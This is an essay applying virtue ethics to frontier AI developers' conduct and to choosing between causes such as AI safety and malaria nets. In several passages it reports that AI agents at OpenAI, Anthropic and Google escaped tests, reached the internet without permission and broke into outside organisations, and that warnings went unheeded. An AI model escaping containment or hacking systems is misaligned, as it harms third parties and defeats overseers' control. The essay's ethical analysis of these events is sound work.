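On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test and hacked at least two other companies. On the first day, 1,134 people signed the statement, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and others from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). By the next day, the statement had more than 1,200 signatories (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

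Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by pressing ahead whatever the others do, although all would be better off if they all held back. Asking a government to step in is a sensible response to that problem, and it is also easy for employees to support. OpenAI itself said, in a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that the world may at some point need to pace AI and that it hoped to help develop the means to do so.

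Suppose Nadia signed on Tuesday and went back to training more capable models on Wednesday. On Kutz's view, she is still taking part in the project, but she has also joined an effort to restrain it. She deserves some credit for that, even though one signature in 1,200 makes almost no difference. By the same reasoning, she can't disown the company's models just because she is one of 5,000 employees.

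On Lepora and Goodin's account, signing "Pacing the Frontier" may show that Nadia doesn't want her company to win a race at any cost, which reduces her shared purpose with it. Signing also makes it harder for her to claim she didn't know about the danger. Her contribution to the risk stays the same unless the letter leads to a slowdown. Stanbury and colleagues suggest a more generous view, since they think people who can achieve little alone can meet their responsibilities by acting together. But they say the response must not be tokenistic, and the letter didn't commit Nadia to doing anything differently at work.

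Employees have made more pointed demands. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* describes a letter in which hundreds of employees urged their leaders to refuse to let the Pentagon use the companies' models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, the signatories believed that officials were playing the companies off against each other, which would work only if none of them knew where the others stood. Because their employers might soon agree to what they opposed, the signatories had more to lose than someone who signs a statement alongside her chief executive.

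Nadia could go further by pledging to stop work on more capable models once half of her fellow researchers, at her own company and its rivals, had made the same pledge. Signing would carry little risk for her until enough others joined. If they did, she would have to stop that work, and the companies would find it hard to replace everyone who stopped.

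## Are frontier AI developers reckless or hubristic?

Whether Nadia is complicit depends on whether her company is doing wrong. A virtue ethicist would also ask what the company's conduct shows about the character of the people who run it. Critics often call AI companies' leaders reckless, arrogant or greedy, and evidence can support or undermine these claims.

### Judging people by their dispositions

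The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* defines a virtue as an excellent trait of character that goes deeper than a habit. An honest woman, for example, tells the truth, but she also notices when a colleague is misleading a customer, dislikes it, and prefers to work with honest people.

Virtue ethicists assess what someone did by considering her motive, what she noticed and how she felt, as well as the result. Suppose two developers each delay a model by six weeks, one because it is worried about the people the model might hurt and the other because it wants good publicity. The delays protect the public equally well, but only the first developer acted out of concern for others. Good luck also doesn't excuse recklessness, so a man who drives home drunk is reckless even if he hits nobody.

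Good motives aren't enough without practical wisdom. We forgive a kind teenager who gives a sick friend the wrong pills, but we expect a pharmacist to know better. Similarly, a founder who sincerely wants to cure cancer can be reckless if she hasn't tried to learn what her systems might do.

In *On Virtue Ethics* (1999), Rosalind Hursthouse points out that the names of virtues and vices supply rules, such as "do what is honest" and "don't do what is cruel". In an earlier paper on abortion, she argued that a person can act callously or thoughtlessly even when exercising a right. So a company might be reckless to train a model even if it has a legal right to, and whether it wrongs the people it exposes to the risk is a separate question.

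### Courage and humility

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle described courage as a mean between cowardice, which is too much fear, and rashness, which is too much confidence. A brave person fears the right things to the right degree and stands firm when there is good reason to. He also distinguished courage from the confidence of people who have often won before, because such people run away when they meet something stronger than they expected. A developer who feels safe because no earlier model caused a disaster has this kind of confidence.

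Courage usually involves accepting danger to oneself. A pilot who flies alone through a storm to deliver medicine may be brave. The same flight looks reckless if she is carrying 200 passengers who expected an ordinary holiday flight, even though she also risks her own life. AI developers resemble the pilot with passengers, because they endanger billions of people who never agreed to the risk.

The philosopher Shannon Vallor adapted these ideas in *Technology and the Virtues* (2016). She thinks new technology makes the future unusually hard to foresee, so we need dispositions for coping with what we can't predict. She describes courage as a disposition towards intelligent fear and hope about the dangers and opportunities that technology brings. Humility involves recognising how little we know and giving up the faith that inventions always increase our control. A humble person can still welcome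 new technology, since blindly condemning it is as much a mistake as blindly embracing it.

The table defines the vices that people most often attribute to AI developers, together with timidity, the opposite failing. (The Greek word *hubris* meant something closer to humiliating another person for pleasure, but the table uses the modern sense.)

| Failing | What it is | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
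|---|---|---|---|
| Recklessness | Knowingly running a grave risk without adequate reason | Carrying on after a warning | Stopping while the danger is still unclear |
| Hubris | Overrating one's power, or one's right to decide for others | More confidence than one's record supports | Letting outsiders refuse permission |
| Greed | Wanting money or power so much that it distorts one's choices | Dropping precautions when they become expensive | Giving up large profits for safety |
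| Self-deception | Believing something because it is convenient | Demanding less proof of welcome conclusions | Saying in advance what would change one's mind |
| Timidity | Withholding great benefits out of excessive fear | Delaying after the reason for delay has gone | Delaying for a definite purpose |

### Admitting the risk

AI leaders can't claim to be unaware of the danger. Häggström notes that in 2023 Altman described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and that Amodei put the risk at between 10% and 25%. Both signed an open letter in May 2023 about the risk of extinction from AI.

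Such statements are honest, but they are also part of the evidence for recklessness, because only someone who knows about a risk can recklessly ignore it. Suppose a bus driver announces that his brakes might fail. We should be grateful if he then opens the doors and waits, but if he locks them and drives down a hill, his announcement proves that he knew the risk. He would have been no better if he had known and kept quiet, so developers can't improve their characters by saying less about the danger. A decent driver also checks his brakes, so developers can't escape the charge by refusing to find out how dangerous their work is.

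The driver might still have an adequate reason, for example if a wildfire was approaching the bus. Amodei defends building AI with a reason of this kind. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, "while building it too fast is reckless". Amodei says Anthropic has looked for a middle way. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the risk of disaster depends on how carefully people build AI, so building it is not like rolling dice with fixed odds.

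If Anthropic really makes everyone safer, its leaders have a good reason to continue, but how they respond to facing that choice also matters. Hursthouse thinks a virtuous person who can't avoid doing something terrible will do it with deep regret. Someone who believes her rivals have forced her to take a 10% risk with everyone's lives should likewise be working hard to end the race. Amodei has called for legislation and for coordination with China, which fits this description, though asking for a law takes less sacrifice than stopping.

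### Were the physicists at Trinity reckless?

Häggström compares AI companies with the Manhattan Project, relying on a report in which physicists called for more work on whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. But the report is dated 1946, a year after the first atomic bomb test, so it doesn't show exactly what the project's leaders knew beforehand.

Accounts differ on whether Manhattan Project physicists ruled out igniting the atmosphere before they tested the bomb. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical physicists, recalled that Emil Konopinski and a colleague had shown in great detail that ignition was impossible, which "put the question really at rest", according to *Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project*. Bethe said Enrico Fermi offered to take bets on it before the test only to relieve the tension. Jason Matheny, who then directed the research centre CSET,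 said that physicists did the calculations ruling it out only after the test, and that by one account Fermi thought the probability might be as high as 10%. Bethe was there, so his memory deserves more weight, but he also had a reason to remember the project as careful.

If Bethe was right, the physicists were not reckless, because they noticed a terrible possibility and investigated it until they were satisfied. Arthur Compton, a senior leader of the project, said nobody should make the bomb without firmly concluding that it couldn't explode the air or the sea. CounterPunch's *Trinity Bomb Test* (2025) quotes his recollection that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. The writer Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton in 1959, reported that the highest probability of catastrophe he would accept was about three in a million. Amodei's lowest estimate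 for AI is more than 30,000 times as high.

AI developers can't yet produce the kind of calculation Compton demanded. The physicists could calculate how fast burning air would lose heat, but no comparable theory predicts what a new AI system will do. PC Gamer reports that AI experts, including the physicist Max Tegmark, want companies to attempt a similar calculation before releasing superintelligence. Refusing even to try would be good evidence that a company is reckless.

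The Manhattan Project is also a warning about motives. Many of the scientists joined because they feared a German bomb, but Germany surrendered two months before the first test. Joseph Rotblat left the project in late 1944, after learning that the Germans had given up trying to build a bomb. Most of his colleagues stayed, and some later admitted that they had hardly stopped to reconsider. An AI company founded to keep superintelligence out of worse hands should ask whether that is still its reason for building it. The bioethicist Jonathan Moreno points out that the physicists also didn't ask the world's population for permission. Today's developers haven't either, and for both groups this is harder to excuse than failing to reconsider their motives.

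### Warnings and pauses in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's escaped agents hacked companies including Hugging Face, and OpenAI later published a technical report on the Hugging Face breach. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that an internal team noticed agents accessing the internet without permission about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. The staff on call decided not to stop the test, and the break-in began two weeks later.

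This looks more like negligence than recklessness. A negligent person fails to notice a danger she should have noticed, while a reckless one sees it and carries on. The staff on call apparently didn't realise how serious the problem was. But according to Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*, OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot". After that, neither OpenAI nor its competitors could say they hadn't been warned.

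Several companies then changed course. In August, OpenAI paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). Anthropic followed with a narrower pause (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). In September, OpenAI also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had raised safety concerns, whereas a thoroughly reckless company would have released it.

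The companies have also differed in how readily they disclosed their own incidents. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic searched 141,000 test runs and revealed that its models had broken into three organisations. It also reports that Google disclosed similar break-ins in September, four months after they happened and only after The Wall Street Journal had asked about them. On this evidence, Anthropic was more forthcoming than Google, although it too began looking only after outside events, in its case OpenAI's embarrassing announcement.

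A pause after a scandal is weak evidence of character, because even a reckless driver slows down after a crash. A cautious developer would also be careful when nobody was watching. Anthropic's most recent delay is more informative because, according to Amodei, no incident prompted it. On 30 November, he announced that the company had postponed training its next model from November until at least January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". But in February the company dropped its pledge to pause if it couldn't make its models safe enough. It would take years of similar choices to show that its caution is well entrenched.

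The delay is also small given how fast Anthropic is moving. METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do, estimated in November that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a year with six weeks missing still brings about as much progress as 92 weeks did at the earlier rate.

### Hubris and self-deception

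Amodei thinks that with the right choices, people can make the risks from AI "very small". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, doubts this. He expects that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower development, more than the United States could sustain without an agreement with China. If Lifland is right, Amodei overrates what his company and his country can achieve alone. Because the problem is hard, this error would be hubris only if he holds his view with more confidence than his evidence supports.

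The industry's history gives some reason to suspect hubris. Häggström recounts that DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for everyone's benefit, that OpenAI's founders didn't trust DeepMind to do it, and that the founders of Anthropic and xAI didn't trust OpenAI. If the leaders of all four companies think their own company can build it most safely, those of at least three are wrong. Surveys find that most drivers consider themselves better than average, so it wouldn't be surprising if founders overrated themselves too.

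Hubris can also concern who gets to decide. Anthropic has invited METR to review its internal data and interview its staff, and has promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. This is evidence of humility, but evaluators who can only report problems have less power than a regulator who can refuse permission. The Tech Trenches post *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to end the delay. Amodei does support laws that would take some of these decisions away from him. If Congress passed one and Anthropic then worked to weaken it, we would have reason to doubt that his humility was sincere.

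In his November essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi remarks that Amodei has to think the risks are manageable, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. Amodei could still be right, just as a surgeon has to believe that she can operate safely and usually can. But people who need a belief tend to examine the evidence against it less carefully, so his promise would mean more if he said what evidence would lead him to stop. In his favour, he has already changed his mind about something inconvenient. In 2023 he thought slowing down made little sense, and now he argues for it.

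### Greed

Building AI has made its developers rich, but this doesn't show that they are greedy, because greed depends on what someone would do for money. We can test for it only when profit and safety conflict.

The evidence from Anthropic is mixed. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* reports that the company raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public on 19 November, and that its founders received nearly $2 billion. Eleven days later, Anthropic announced that it would delay training a new model and its shares rose by 15.9%, so the delay doesn't look like a sacrifice. But Tech Trenches, which is otherwise scornful, notes that funds tracking a major index had to buy the shares that day, which makes it hard to know how much of the rise came from the announcement. Anthropic's prospectus had also warned investors that safety measures could reduce its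 revenue.

The company's choice of what to delay is more telling. Anthropic kept releasing commercial models, including one ten days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down and two more ten days before the share sale. Under its new rule, it will wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it to improve its successors, whereas Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Perhaps he thinks a longer wait would be pointless unless competitors had to wait as well. But a critic can fairly say that he has been most cautious where caution hurts Anthropic's business least. Amodei replies that Anthropic has given up revenue many times, for example by holding back a model called Mythos for four months earlier in the year.

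### Could developers be too timid?

Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If people held back such treatments out of exaggerated fear, they would be guilty of timidity, even if nobody blamed them.

A rough calculation helps us judge whether the fear is exaggerated. Bostrom puts deaths at 170,000 a day. If AI could prevent all of them, and a six-week delay postponed this by six weeks, about 7 million more people would die, or 0.09% of everyone alive. Counting only people now alive, the delay is therefore worthwhile if it cuts the chance of everyone dying by 0.09 percentage points, or about a hundredth of a 10% risk. These assumptions favor AI as much as possible, so a short delay hardly seems timid to anyone who thinks the risk is as high as 10%.

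Longer pauses need a better justification. On the same assumptions, a ten-year pause would result in about 620 million deaths and would have to reduce risk by nearly 8 percentage points to make up for them. A virtue ethicist wouldn't decide on this arithmetic alone, but someone who supported such a pause without considering those deaths would be missing something important. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible to allow time for negotiations with China, and to resume slowly if those fail. His position is cautious rather than timid because he gives the pause a purpose and has a plan for failure.

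### Would anyone else behave better?

Social psychologists have found that trivial features of a situation can affect people's behavior more than we would expect. In a 1973 experiment, John Darley and Daniel Batson sent seminary students to another building to give a talk. On the way, each passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of the students who thought they had plenty of time, 63% stopped to help, compared with only 10% of those who thought they were late, even though some of the late students were about to speak on the parable of the Good Samaritan.

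Hurka (2020) explains in *Virtues and vices* that some philosophers conclude from such findings that virtue ethics relies on traits that don't exist. If these philosophers are right, it may be a mistake to ask whether AI developers are reckless, because the developers are in a hurry and most people in a hurry behave like this. OpenAI makes the related argument that more careful companies will be at a disadvantage without shared standards, according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*.

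Defenders of virtue ethics can reply that Aristotle never thought virtue was common. The experiment shows that most people aren't reliably kind, but one student in ten stopped even when he was late. A wise person who knows how haste affects her will try not to be in a hurry. By asking governments to slow the whole industry down, AI leaders are trying to change the situation that tempts them, as we should hope a fallible person would. The same reasoning counts against their decision to enter the race, since most of them knew how competition affects people.

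Competition can't fully explain how AI developers behave, because Google, Anthropic and OpenAI are in much the same race yet handled their incidents differently. Häggström also stresses that explaining why someone acts badly doesn't excuse them.

### Can a company be reckless?

A company can take a risk that most of its leaders consider too high. This counts against the view that only individuals have characters, so that calling OpenAI reckless is just a loose way of criticising its executives. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit discuss the kind of voting that can produce such a decision. Suppose a board will release a model only if it is both harmless to users and secure against theft. Ana thinks it is harmless but not secure, Ben thinks it is secure but not harmless, and Cal thinks it is both. If the directors vote on each condition separately, both pass by two votes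 to one and the company releases the model, although Ana and Ben each believe it is dangerous.

The warnings before the Hugging Face breach may have failed to prompt action in a similar way. One team saw agents reaching the internet in May, and other people dismissed the alarm in June. Perhaps nobody involved was reckless. But a company in which warnings don't reach anyone who will act on them has a lasting tendency to run risks, one that can survive even if every employee leaves. This tendency is enough like a vice that we can judge the company by it and demand change.

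Companies don't feel fear or regret, so they can't be brave or humble in the full sense that Aristotle and Vallor have in mind. Their leaders can, and those leaders decide whom the company rewards. If executives promote the engineer who ships a model early and ignore the one who stopped a dangerous test, they share the blame for the culture that results.

### Humanity as an adolescent

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord suggests that we can think of humanity as a single agent with its own virtues and vices. He compares it to an adolescent whose strength is growing faster than its self-control, and thinks it is especially short of patience and prudence. For example, he says humanity spends more each year on ice cream than on making sure that new technologies don't destroy it. Amodei made a similar comparison in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Quartz quotes him doubting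 that our political and social systems are mature enough for the power that AI will give us.

This helps to explain how a civilisation could destroy itself even if few of its people are reckless. Each buyer of ice cream is behaving reasonably, and perhaps each company that fears its rivals is too. Individual virtue might not be enough to prevent such a catastrophe, because nobody can be prudent on behalf of 8 billion others.

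Humanity sometimes acts together, which counts against the objection that it is even less like a person than a company is, since it has no board and makes no decisions. In 1987, for example, governments agreed to limit the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer, before scientists had settled every question about the harm, and every country has since joined the agreement. That was easier than slowing AI would be, because manufacturers could sell substitutes and no government expected the old chemicals to help it dominate the others.

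## Can virtue ethics say which cause should come first?

We can judge how a company builds AI in terms of virtue and vice. It is less clear that virtue ethics can help someone choose which cause to support. If an act is right when a virtuous person would characteristically do it, a donor choosing between malaria nets and AI safety seems to get no answer, because we can imagine virtuous people supporting either.

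According to Borçin, critics have continually complained that virtue ethics gives no definite guidance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the objection with a student who prefers music but whose parents want her to study engineering. To apply virtue ethics, she apparently has to ask what Socrates would study in her circumstances.

Suppose Karim, a 25-year-old programmer, has $20,000 in savings and a mother who will need daily help for the last three years of her life. He could give the money to malaria nets, live on it abroad while he retrains for AI safety, or live on it at home while he looks after her. At $5,000 per death averted, the nets would save four lives in expectation. If a career in AI safety has the same effect as $8 million of the AI spending we considered earlier, it would cut everyone's risk of death by one in 1.25 million, saving 6,400 lives in expectation,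 though it would almost certainly save nobody.

Virtue ethicists reply that people need good judgement to apply any theory. Two people who both maximise expected value can disagree about Karim's savings if they disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is. But they at least agree about what evidence would settle their dispute, and it isn't obvious that two virtue ethicists would.

### Rules drawn from the vices

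Hursthouse would direct Karim to rules based on the names of virtues and vices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that we have far more words for vices than for virtues, so most of the guidance is about what to avoid. It would be callous of Karim to leave his mother with nobody to look after her, and feckless to spend his savings on retraining for work he has no talent for. It would also be presumptuous to assume that he is indispensable to AI safety, and short-sighted to dismiss the danger because it is unfamiliar.

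These rules exclude many bad choices without ranking the good ones. If Karim's sister can look after their mother, he could choose any of the three options without showing a vice. Hursthouse accepts this sort of result, since she thinks two virtuous people facing the same dilemma may act differently and both act well. That seems right for most career choices, but anyone who thinks expected lives matter will find it hard to believe that 6,400 of them make no difference to the choice.

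### Hitting a virtue's target

In *A Virtue Ethical Account of Right Action*, Swanton (2001) argues that whether an act is right can depend on its success as well as on the agent's motives. On her view, each virtue has a field (what it concerns) and a target (what it aims at). Generosity's field is the sharing of time, talent and property, and its target is to share them in ways that benefit others. A man who gives his diabetic neighbour a large box of chocolates means well but misses the target, as does a donor who supports a charity that doesn't work.

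Karim's gift of nets would almost certainly hit the target, because it would help to protect about 6,600 people. His AI research would almost certainly prevent no deaths, but it could still hit the target. A lifeguard who watches a pool all summer does her job well even if no swimmer gets into trouble, because her target is to protect people. But she would probably save a swimmer who was drowning, whereas if the risk from AI is 10%, Karim's work would have only a one in 125,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe that was otherwise going to happen. He can more plausibly claim to hit the target as part of a large research effort than on his own.

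An act can also hit one virtue's target and miss another's. Swanton describes three standards for when such an act is right: it must be the best available, good enough, or merely not vicious overall. The strictest standard would require Karim to know which option is best, which is what he was asking. Under the most lenient, he might be allowed to keep his savings if his mother had other help.

According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Target Centred Virtue Ethics*, Swanton's later view is that an act must fall within an acceptable range in respects such as its timing, its extent and the people it concerns. Timing matters here because Karim could look after his mother now and retrain at 28, but that plan would fail if the main danger from AI came within the next three years.

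### Empathy and distance

In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, Singer argued that distance makes no difference to our duty to help. Michael Slote appeals to empathy in his reply, *Famine, affluence, and virtue* (2007). He thinks an act is wrong if it shows a lack of fully developed empathic concern for others. Even a very caring person feels more for a child drowning in front of her than for one she has only read about, so on his view it is worse to walk past the first child than to send no money to the second. A review of *The Ethics of Care and Empathy* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes Slote's claim that differences in the strength of developed empathy match our moral intuitions "pretty well".

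Slote applies the same idea to time. Suppose we can spend money either on rescuing ten trapped miners or on safety equipment that will save thirty miners in later accidents. He thinks someone who buys the equipment shows too little empathy for the trapped men. By the same reasoning, Karim's mother would come first, then the children who need nets, and then the possible victims of a catastrophe that hasn't started.

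In *Overriding Virtue*, Chappell (2019) objects that even if human empathy naturally favoured people of our own race, racism would still be wrong. We therefore need some standard for criticising our feelings, and that standard might also require us to help the later miners. *Empathy and Ethics* makes the related point that we show tolerance most clearly towards people whose projects don't appeal to us. Similarly, we may owe something to people whose danger we can't vividly imagine.

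To decide about the miners, Chappell asks what you would choose if you didn't know which miner you were. With an equal chance of being any of the 40, you would have a 25% chance of surviving if we rescued the trapped men and a 75% chance if we bought the equipment. But this test adds up benefits across people, as in Rüger's hostage case. That hardly matters when each miner stands to gain his life, but it matters much more for AI safety, where the test would favour Karim's research even though the research barely changes any one person's prospects.

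Chappell thinks imperfect people need a virtue he calls abstract benevolence. Someone who has it lets impartial reasons override her sympathy for the most visible needs when other needs are greater. He draws on Bertrand Russell, who admired the rare ability to be moved emotionally by statistics. Someone with abstract benevolence would still feel torn about the people she passes over, because one person can't replace another the way one £20 note can replace another.

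Chappell also allows that people may have special obligations to meet before they help strangers. In Dickens's *Bleak House*, Mrs Jellyby neglects her children while she organises a project in Africa, and we object to the neglect rather than the philanthropy. If Karim owes his mother care, impartial concern for strangers should guide only how he uses the time and money he has left after caring for her.

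| View | If only Karim can look after his mother | If his sister can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Hursthouse | He should go home | Any of the three |
| Swanton, on the "good enough" standard | He should probably go home | Any option he can carry out well |
| Slote | He should go home | Going home or nets, since choosing AI safety may show too little empathy |
| Chappell, allowing for special obligations | He should go home | Whatever helps most, which is AI safety if we take the estimate at face value |

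Karim can therefore get a clear answer if his mother depends on him. The views differ on what he should do if she doesn't, and most people choosing between charities are in that second situation.

### People who aren't virtuous yet

Johnson (2003), in *Virtue and right*, argues that we shouldn't always do what a virtuous person would do. His cases involve improving oneself and avoiding temptation. For example, a habitual liar might have good reason to keep a list of his lies, but an honest person would have no lies to list. Nieswandt and Hlobil, in *Virtues for the Imperfect*, explain that we can construct such counterexamples from any situation that a fully virtuous person could never be in.

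Suppose Karim loses interest in every cause after a few months. He should probably commit his savings to monthly donations, though a steadfast person wouldn't need to. Or suppose an AI company wants to offer him a huge salary to make its models more capable. Someone less tempted by money could hear the offer and refuse it, but if Karim knows he would accept, he shouldn't go to the meeting. Similarly, a perfectly benevolent person might feel the difference between a thousand deaths and a million, but most of us have trouble feeling it and have to compare the numbers.

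In *Four Solutions to the Alleged Incompleteness of Virtue Ethics*, McAleer interprets Johnson as showing that virtue ethics leaves out some duties. One of McAleer's solutions is to call an act wrong only if a vicious person would do it. This would permit Karim's precautions but leave him even freer in choosing a cause. Another solution is to say that acts of self-improvement are wrong but still good to do, which sounds odd when the act is refusing to meet an employer who would corrupt you.

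In *How to Think About Virtue and Right*, Tiberius proposes defining right action by the virtuous person's reasons instead of her acts. A steadfast woman keeps giving because people need help, and that is also a reason for Karim to donate automatically. This seems the most useful reply for someone choosing a cause. He should ask what a better person would care about, and then what he can do about it, given his faults.

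### Must benevolence respond to numbers?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, practical wisdom includes knowing how to produce real benefits. When the people who need help are far away, that usually means looking at statistics. Suppose a donor can vaccinate either ten children or 1,000 equally vulnerable children for the same money. If she picks the ten because their charity has a nicer brochure, she doesn't care enough about the children.

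A benevolent person therefore has to consider how many people would benefit, at least when the benefits are similar in size and certainty. It doesn't follow that benefiting 1,000 times as many people gives us a reason exactly 1,000 times as strong, or that halving the probability of a benefit halves the strength of the reason. Someone who maximises expected value accepts both claims, but we can't derive them from what it means to care about people.

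Caring people sometimes take very small risks seriously. A parent fastens her child's seatbelt for every short drive, although the chance of a fatal crash on any one trip is far below one in a million. But fastening a seatbelt takes a few seconds, and a child takes thousands of trips while growing up. A parent who never let her child in a car would be overprotective. Karim's career would take 40 years and change each person's risk of death by less than one in a million, so neither example settles whether he should choose it.

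Competence with evidence also includes knowing how far to trust an estimate. The research would save more lives in expectation than the nets unless the figure of 6,400 is at least 1,600 times too high. Even that margin may not be enough, because nobody has measured what an AI safety researcher achieves, and some safety research might make a catastrophe more likely. A practically wise person might therefore prefer the nets without being indifferent to numbers. She could also reasonably prefer the research if she had looked carefully at a particular project and found it promising.

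### Does ranking causes distort what we see?

Crary (2021) argues in *Against ‘Effective Altruism’* that the attempt to rank causes rests on a mistake. Effective altruists try to judge from what they sometimes call the point of view of the universe, which means ignoring their own attachments and feelings. Crary draws on Elizabeth Anscombe, Philippa Foot and Iris Murdoch to argue that we need a trained sensibility to recognise what matters in a situation. If she is right, people who set that sensibility aside tend to read into the facts whatever moral position they already favour.

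Crary takes from Foot the idea that benevolence is one aim within morality, alongside others such as giving people what they are owed. Sometimes we should pursue one of these other aims instead of helping people, and Crary denies that the result is then morally worse because people are less well off. On this view, there is no single quantity called "the most good" for Karim to produce. If he owes his mother care, going home doesn't sacrifice 6,400 expected lives for a private attachment.

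One commenter on *Alice Crary's philosophical-institutional critique of EA* suggests that effective altruists could count justice as part of the good they try to maximise and weight it separately from benevolence. Crary could reply that we have no neutral way to set those weights. For example, how much Karim's mother can ask of him depends on their history, which he understands better than an outside adviser could.

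But a trained sensibility can also mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Murdoch's remark that in the moral life the enemy is "the fat relentless ego". Karim might neglect his mother because he enjoys thinking of himself as saving humanity, or neglect everyone else because he enjoys being needed at home. Comparing causes impartially is one way to catch the second mistake. Karim can also accept Crary's argument and still compare two malaria charities with the same aim. The argument counts most against comparisons between very different aims, such as caring for a parent and reducing a risk to everyone.

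Crary also argues that effective altruists' measurements favour simple projects with quick results over coordinated attempts to change institutions. Her main example is animal charities, where a leading evaluator gave most of its top ratings in 2019 to groups that seek better conditions on factory farms. This objection applies more to malaria nets than to AI safety, whose supporters already rely on estimates that nobody can test. It might lead someone worried about AI to campaign for public control of the technology instead of funding technical research.

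### Virtue and humanity's survival

Philosophers have written much more about virtue and famine than about virtue and extinction. For instance, Cullity's *International Aid and the Scope of Kindness* approaches Singer's question through the virtue of kindness. The few works on virtue and existential risk mostly don't address a donor's choice. Riedener's *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective* (2021) considers the subject using Thomas Aquinas's ethics. *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks* discusses whether a whole civilisation can have virtues. The Effective Altruism Forum's page on the *ethics of existential risk* lists such virtues among Ord's five grounds for protecting humanity, but a virtue of humanity as a whole doesn't determine what any one person should do.

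Foot's own theory could connect virtue with survival more directly. She thought we judge a living thing by how members of its species live when they flourish, so an oak with shallow, weak roots is a defective oak. One could argue that a way of life can't count as flourishing if it would predictably wipe out the species. People can foresee dangers to their distant descendants and try to prevent them. On this argument, a trait that led us knowingly into extinction would not be a virtue, however attractive it seemed.

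We could use this argument to condemn a society that built AI it expected to kill everyone, without counting future lives. A critic could ask why a person's goodness should depend on what happens to her species. The argument is also little help to Karim, because humanity can survive while most people work on other things.

### Leaving it to people with different callings

Perhaps nobody has to put AI safety first. A fishing village with 300 adults may need eight volunteers for its lifeboat. If eight people feel drawn to the work, the teacher and the doctor can keep doing their jobs, and nobody has to decide whether rescue at sea matters more than education. Similarly, if AI safety needs 10,000 people and 10,000 suitable people want to work on it, Karim can go home to his mother or give money for bed nets without neglecting the danger. Virtue ethics suits this arrangement well because it allows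 different people to lead different good lives.

The arrangement fails if only five people volunteer for the lifeboat. A virtuous villager will notice the empty places and treat them as a reason to reconsider, even if she would rather paint. The reason is stronger for a good sailor with no children than for the village's only doctor. With AI, it is stronger for a programmer than for a cellist, and stronger for Karim once his mother no longer needs him.

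But a lifeboat has a fixed number of seats, whereas nobody knows how many people AI safety needs. To judge whether there is a shortage, Karim has to compare what one more person would achieve in AI safety with what he could achieve elsewhere. This requires him to compare causes, though not to decide which one matters most overall.

There is also reason to expect a shortage of people for this work. If Slote is right about empathy, fewer people will feel called to prevent a disaster that hasn't happened than to help patients they can see. Companies may also draw people away if they pay more for making models powerful than for making them safe. A community can respond by training people for neglected work, paying them properly and honouring them as villages honour lifeboat crews.

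An official deciding how much of a $10 billion budget to spend on AI safety can't rely on her own calling, because she is spending other people's money on dangers that they face. She can divide the budget among hospitals, malaria nets and AI safety without believing that there is a single correct ranking of causes. But she owes the people who get less a reason, and she can't give one without comparing how much each programme would help.
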